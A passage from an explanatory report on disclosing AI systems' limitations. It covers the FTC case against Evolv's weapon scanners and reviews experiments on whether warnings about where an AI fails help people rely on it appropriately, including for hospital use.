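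But a trial of this size can reveal a recurring kind of error. If a tool reversed a negation in one summary in 100, about 17 of the 1,680 would contain the error. Doctors who compared the summaries with the records could find these and tell their colleagues what to look for. A hospital whose vendor claims an extremely low error rate should use its trial to look for recurring kinds of error, and ask the vendor for the raw counts behind the rate.

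### School weapon detection since the settlement

The settlement does not seem to have hurt Evolv's sales much. The company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). Evolv now also sells an X-ray bag scanner, and its brochure for the two products says that sending bags through the X-ray reduces false alarms, so Express can be set to a higher sensitivity. Evolv now discloses the trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms that Utica discovered after the stabbing, but presents it as a reason to buy the scanner too.

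Other companies' products have had similar problems. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that a school helping to train a detector called Wi-AI had switched it off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes an AI camera system making that mistake outside a Baltimore high school. Such false alarms can be dangerous. EFF warns that officers who expect a gun may hurt someone who is unarmed.

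The errors were obvious to staff at the Pennsylvania school, so it did not need a regulator to step in. Regulators are more useful when a system misses things that its users cannot see. Shortly before it sued Evolv, the FTC had announced five other cases over deceptive AI claims or uses. Its testimony to the Senate still describes a broad mandate against deceptive practices (FTC, 2026).

### Whether the law rewards silence

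Laws against deception apply to what a company tells its customers, and to what it leaves out if the omission makes the rest misleading. A company that says little runs less risk than one that makes detailed claims. The table compares four things a scanner company might tell a school about knives.

| Statement | Legal risk | Use to the school |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Detects all weapons" | High | Harmful, because staff may rely on it |
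| "Some weapons may get through" | Low | Very little |
| "Missed 42% of large knives in a 2022 test" | Low if the test was sound | Staff know to search bags or raise the sensitivity |
| Nothing | Low, unless other claims become misleading | None |

The law gives the company a good reason to drop the false claim, but no reason to replace it with the precise figure rather than the vague warning. The figure requires a proper test, competitors can quote it, and it can go out of date when the software changes. The warning that "some weapons may get through" will always be true.

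However, a company can still be charged for what it leaves out. The FTC's second count against Evolv was that it had advertised the 2022 test without disclosing its own role in it. A company could face the same charge if it publishes only its favourable results, but not if it publishes none.

Evolv has another reason to say little in public, because students could exploit a published weakness. In *Creating a safer and more welcoming learning environment*, the company says it tells only "trusted security professionals" and partners about the scanner's limitations. The FTC could have required Evolv to give every school customer the scanner's detection rates in confidence before the school signed a contract.

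The Texas settlement shows that a regulator can get a company to disclose its product's limitations. But the settlement covered only one company, and it came after hospitals had already bought the product. A documentation law such as Article 13 of the EU AI Act would apply to every developer of a high-risk system, before the sale.

Until such a law applies, buyers can use existing law by asking vendors specific questions in writing. A school could ask what share of knives the scanner detected at each sensitivity setting, and how many harmless students it stopped. A hospital could ask how often a summary reversed a negation, and who decided which errors were severe. A vendor can refuse to answer, but the buyer will notice, and a false answer could be evidence of deception.

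## Experiments that told people where an AI fails

Model cards, contract terms and notices from regulators prevent mistakes only if somebody reads the warning and then decides differently. Experiments testing this have measured different things. Some measure trust, a person's general attitude to the system. Others measure confidence, meaning how sure people are that they can tell when to rely on it. Only a few measure whether people made correct decisions. A hospital needs appropriate reliance, which means that staff accept the AI's output when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Lower trust is not the same thing, because someone suspicious of every output will also reject correct ones.

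### Notes on the examples an AI gets wrong

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people online for *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* and gave each of them one of three labelling tasks: deciding whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, naming what a satellite image showed, or naming the species of a bird. In each task, a third of the participants worked alone and a third saw an AI's answer. The rest also saw the AI's answer, with a short note added whenever an example belonged to a group on which the AI did badly.

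Each participant labelled 30 examples. The researchers staged the AI's answers, fixing how many would be right. The AI got 19 of 20 ordinary examples right, two of five in one group of examples where it was weak, and one of five in another. Its overall accuracy was 73% (22 of 30), but the researchers told participants it was 90%. Both groups of participants with an AI heard the same inflated figure, so it probably had little effect on the comparison between them.

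For the reviews, the AI did poorly on those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. In the other two tasks, it confused pairs that look alike: golf courses and meadows, glaciers and clouds, two kinds of wren, and two kinds of woodpecker. Each note included a rate, such as the AI confusing the two woodpeckers 80% of the time.

The paper plots most of its averages without printing them, but its confidence intervals give the size of the significant differences.

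| Task | Working alone | With the AI | With the AI and notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel reviews | 56% | No significant difference from working alone | About 70% |
| Satellite images | About 90% | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Not printed | No significant difference | About 8 points above working alone |

The gain was about 14 points for reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and 8 points for birds (0 to 16). With the notes, people labelling birds beat both the AI and the people who worked alone. People labelling reviews would have done slightly better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

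Both gains are relative to people who had no AI. A hospital that already uses an AI tool needs to know what the notes add, but adding them to the AI made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. With about 23 people in each group, the study was probably too small to detect an improvement of less than eight points. It is good evidence that people can do better with an AI and notes than with no AI, but much weaker evidence that the notes themselves help.

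### Why a note helped with woodpeckers and not with reviews

The notes were supposed to help people override the AI where it was weak. This clearly happened in one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People working without the AI could tell a red-headed woodpecker from a red-bellied one fairly well. People who saw the AI's answer without the note tended to accept it and did significantly worse, and adding the note brought accuracy back up.

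In the satellite task, people could see that a glacier was not a cloud, and they corrected the AI without any prompting. In the review task, people working alone were right 56% of the time, barely better than chance, so when warned that the AI was probably wrong, they could do little more than guess. A note seems to help most when people could find the right answer themselves but would otherwise defer to the AI.

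Strictly speaking, nobody had to judge the flagged reviews at all. A review is either genuine or fake, so when an AI is right one time in five, choosing the opposite answer is right four times in five. A participant who accepted the AI's answer on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten flagged ones would have scored

$$\frac{19 + 3 + 4}{30} \approx 87\%$$

without knowing anything about fake reviews. The average was about 70%. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes did not make it clear enough whether people should override the AI. "Choose the opposite answer" might have worked better than a percentage.

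Few real gaps allow such a simple instruction. The tool in the earlier example missed 45% of untreated collapsed lungs, but its all-clear was still correct for about 99% of patients without a chest drain, because few of them had the condition. A doctor who reversed every all-clear would almost always be wrong. The doctor has to look at the image again, which helps only if they can see what the tool missed.

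### More reliance on the AI elsewhere

The second effect, which surprised the researchers, was that people who saw notes on the weak groups seemed to rely more on the AI for everything else, where it was 95% accurate. On ordinary reviews, people with only the AI scored about 14 points higher than people working alone, and people with the AI and notes scored about 21 points higher. On ordinary satellite images, the gains were about 4.5 points without notes and 5.5 with them. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable when its errors fall into a few predictable groups. They call the increased reliance the more consistent of the two effects, but they report no significant difference on the ordinary examples between people who had the AI with notes and people who had it without them.

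If the effect is real, it could be dangerous when a developer has found only some of a tool's gaps. The researchers had designed their AI to be reliable outside the flagged groups, but a hospital can't assume that its tool is. A note about patients without a chest drain might lead doctors to check other patients less carefully, including those in a group where nobody has yet discovered that the tool fails. The note should therefore say that the tool may also be unreliable for patients it doesn't mention.

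People also needed practice to use the notes well. Among those who saw them, accuracy rose by about 0.6 points per example in the review task and 0.3 in the bird task, or roughly 18 and 9 points from the first example to the last. In the review task, they were at first about as accurate as people who had only the AI. Staff do not get this kind of practice from reading a line in a manual.

The notes did not significantly change participants' ratings of how much they trusted the AI, how helpful it was or whether they would use it again. A survey of these opinions alone would have missed the improvement on woodpeckers, and a hospital that only surveyed its staff could miss a similar improvement.

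### Three rules for a useful note

Cabrera and colleagues followed three rules when they wrote the notes:

- **Actionable:** the note should help people decide whether to override the AI, and how.
- **Simple:** it should be short and easy to remember.
- **Significant:** it should cover only behaviour that is common or has serious consequences, because people start to ignore constant alerts.

The rules come from earlier research, and the experiment did not compare notes that followed them with notes that broke them. The researchers say the review notes fell short of the first rule, which may be why the notes failed.

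Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, offer a way to measure the third rule. For any group of cases, they calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}} \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

When a group has high coverage, a warning about it addresses a large share of the AI's mistakes. A high error ratio means that people who follow the warning will waste little time on cases the AI gets right. The researchers used a minimum ratio of 0.5, meaning the AI is wrong on at least a third of the group's cases, and they note that a lower minimum may make sense in medicine.

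They applied these measures to 4,900 school maths problems, sorted by the skill each requires. The table compares the results with those for the staged AI above and with the invented model-card entry for the collapsed-lung tool. In that entry, the tool caught 110 of 200 cases without a drain and 720 of 800 with one.

| System | Groups to warn about | Coverage | Error ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
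| Staged AI in the labelling tasks | 2 | 88% | 2.3 |
| Collapsed-lung tool (missed cases only) | 1 | 53% | 0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on school maths | 5 | 38% | At least 0.5 |
| GPT-4o on school maths | 1 | 11% | At least 0.5 |

The labelling experiment was therefore an unusually favourable test, because two notes covered seven of the AI's eight errors. A perfect warning about GPT-4o's one weak topic would have covered only 11% of its errors, leaving people to find the rest unaided. That share, and the one for the other OpenAI model, may be slightly too low because the researchers left out one topic with 0% accuracy. Groups based on something other than school topics might cover more errors, but somebody would have to find those groups first.

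### Teaching people a model's weak spots in advance

Training people does not require software that recognises when a case belongs to a group the AI handles poorly, as notes on the screen do. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds groups of cases where people rely on an AI too much or too little, describes each group in plain language, and teaches people whether to use or ignore the AI there. After this training, people classified certain images more accurately with an AI's help, but they did no better than before on general-knowledge and exam questions with help from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

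Stringham and colleagues investigated why the second attempt failed, and found that poor descriptions may be part of the reason. They tested how well the method recovered weak topics they already knew about, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its best average was 3.25, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out key details and could mislead people. Simply giving GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common worked better in most of the tests, with a best average of about 4.5.

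The other part of the answer is that the earlier study measured success by how many questions people answered correctly with the AI's help. Someone who has learned that the AI is bad at a topic may still use its answer because they know even less. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they *would* use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the same descriptions as in the earlier study, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the AI would fail. The average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

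This is encouraging but thin evidence. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and there was no control group that answered the questions twice without the training. The researchers gave up on recruiting people online after pilot tests in which few participants seemed to understand the task. Even after the training, at least one person judged only about a quarter of the questions correctly.

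The training also made people's predictions worse on some topics. Their accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Each of these figures is based on very few questions. People had apparently applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. A nurse who learns that a tool is unreliable for "complex patients" could make the same mistake, but would be much less likely to if the description were "patients without a chest drain".

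Hospitals need more than a prediction of when the AI will fail. The paper leaves open what people should do when they know they should not use the AI but cannot do the task without it. Hospital staff might call a colleague or order another test, and a warning could specify which.

### General warnings change attitudes more than decisions

Most AI products come with a much vaguer warning, such as "AI can make mistakes." In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a more detailed warning would help people who ask chatbots about their health. One group of their 500 participants saw only the standard line. The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example from a health conversation. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations.

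The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, or by 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health-specific risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Adding an explanation of how language models work made no significant difference. The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

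Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot averaged 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but few wrote what they would check or how. These results are unsurprising, because the cards described risks of chatbots in general and gave no failure rate for any kind of question.

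Higher confidence may have been the wrong thing to hope for, though. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to rely on them. If the cards made these people less sure, that could be an improvement, but the study did not measure whether anyone relied on a chatbot when they should not have.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure it. They gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the logic questions, the advice was right half the time. Some people saw it as it was, and the others saw one of three altered versions:

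- with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem"
- with the words the model was least sure of highlighted
- with an argument for the answer but not the answer itself

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the rate at which people took good advice divided by the rate at which they took bad advice, so a value of 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

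| Version of the advice | Took good advice | Resisted bad advice | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting helped people resist bad advice, but it seems to have made them reject more good advice too, although that second effect was not statistically significant. Whether this lower reliance is an improvement depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held for a tool that gave good advice 90 times in 100, highlighting would lead people to reject about 13 more good pieces of advice and only two more bad ones.

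Only the reminder improved both rates, and its ratio was the only one significantly better than that of the unaltered advice. This happened on the logic questions but not on the jars. Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons, counting three ways of scoring the jars, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. None of the versions significantly improved the final answers. Across all versions, people got 36% of the logic questions right alone and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always kept their own answer when it was right and taken the advice when it was right. Their confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they had judged it correctly.

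One trial tested a general warning on medical students, which is closer to hospital use. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far the students followed its advice on diagnoses. The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that descriptions of where a system fails look more promising. To support the second conclusion, it says the labelling experiment improved error detection in all three tasks, but the improvement was clear for only one group of woodpeckers.

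### Specific limitations that people cannot use

A specific warning can still be of little use. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 people in the UK one of five introductions, then showed them a real skin-cancer classifier's results on 15 images. The fullest introduction demonstrated that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result a lot, even though the mark on the skin was the same.

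People who learned this trusted the individual results slightly *more* than people who got the least information, at about 73 against 67 out of 100. The limitation itself may not be the reason, because another group saw similar examples without the demonstration and gave ratings that were not significantly different. A fuller introduction of any kind may make a system seem more trustworthy. People also could not act on the limitation, because they could not tell from a photograph whether a small rotation would have changed the result.

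Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the classifier's actual performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Part of the 31% probably arises because the classifier did better on some sets of images than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everybody gave the same rating. For the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained about 6% of the variation and the introductions about 5%. The researchers also found no sign that people's trust became more accurate over the 15 cases.

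Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found a possible reason why a warning might raise trust. In a small exploratory survey, 52 people rated short texts about finance, health and AI, with disclaimers in different positions. Some respondents took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest or aware of its limits. The disclaimer's position did not significantly change how much people felt it had influenced them. But these ratings are hard to trust, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at an average of 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and 3.40 when it was in bold. The survey did not test whether disclaimers improved anyone's decisions.

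### Fixing the gap, hiding the answer or warning people

Cabrera and colleagues argue that a model is often hard to fix even when its developer knows where it fails. Nobody can correct a neural network by editing one faulty rule. Developers in earlier studies said that repairing one problem caused failures elsewhere, and some avoided updates for that reason. The necessary training data may also be expensive or hard to collect. Cabrera and colleagues think notes let people work with an imperfect model in the meantime, and new notes can describe what has changed after an update.

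This is a good reason to warn people now, but it does not justify leaving the fault in place. Annalise's chest X-ray product, whose developers had labelled chest drains in its training data, did not have the older model's gap. Some fixes do not require retraining, such as the sentence in the prompt that stopped language models from correcting users' beliefs. A warning also leaves staff to catch the error every time, and a developer that has issued one may feel less pressure to repair the model.

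Customers need the warning even after a successful fix, because they update slowly. Hospitals that kept using Epic's first sepsis model after the second came out still needed to know what was wrong with the first.

The labelling experiment did not test a third option, hiding the AI's answer on examples from the weak groups. Its notes appeared only on those examples, so a real product that worked this way would have to recognise them, and it could then hide the answer instead of adding a note. On the woodpeckers, people who worked alone did significantly better than people who saw the AI's answer without a note, and the paper reports no significant difference between people who worked alone and people who saw the answer with a note. Hiding the answer might therefore have worked as well as explaining when to doubt it, without requiring anyone to read an explanation.

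However, hiding all of a tool's results can waste useful information. A tool that catches 55% of collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain still helps when it raises an alarm. If the software can detect drains, it could show alarms for all patients but give the all-clear only to those with a drain. If it cannot, only the doctor knows that the patient has no drain, and the best the developer can do is warn doctors until it has a better model.

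### From short online tasks to a hospital

None of these experiments took place on a hospital ward. The people in the labelling study earned $2 for about 15 minutes' work, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Cabrera and colleagues expect that doctors and lawyers may notice an AI's failures more often, or be less influenced by notes. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, including the one with medical students and a field experiment with management consultants, but none involved practising doctors or lawyers.

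What a warning can do depends on the reader's expertise. A radiologist who looks again at an X-ray can often see a collapsed lung that the tool missed, just as people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look. A lawyer can open the opinion and check who is speaking. For a nurse who cannot read the X-ray, the same warning is more like the notes on hotel reviews, and it should include an instruction, such as asking a doctor to read the image now. One document for the whole hospital would therefore suit only some of its readers.

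Expertise does not fully protect people from an AI's mistakes, though. Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians made more errors than usual after seeing wrong AI predictions. The review also warns that even experts may struggle to tell where an AI is likely to do poorly.

The short tasks are least informative about what happens over months. Participants encountered eight AI errors in 30 examples and saw a note on every third one, and the law-school test was even shorter. A hospital doctor may see the same warning hundreds of times before it matters. Bo and colleagues caution that a fixed reminder may lose its effect as people get used to it, and the Dutch doctors who expected colleagues to stop reading pop-ups had the same worry. But hospitals can train staff and discuss missed cases with them over a long period, which none of the online studies could do.

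A hospital also cannot rely on how well a model does by itself. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using them identified the conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual sources.

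A hospital could test a warning of its own without putting patients at risk. Doctors would read old X-rays with the tool's results beside them, and see no warning, a general one, or one about patients without a chest drain. Suppose they catch 70% of untreated collapsed lungs with the general warning and the hospital hopes for 85% with the specific one. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that improvement requires

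$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{(0.85-0.70)^2} \approx 118$$

readings of untreated collapsed lungs for each version of the warning, and somewhat more if each doctor reads several. The test set should also include patients with drains and patients with healthy lungs. Otherwise the hospital could not tell whether the warning had made doctors better at spotting the tool's mistakes or only more inclined to disagree with it.
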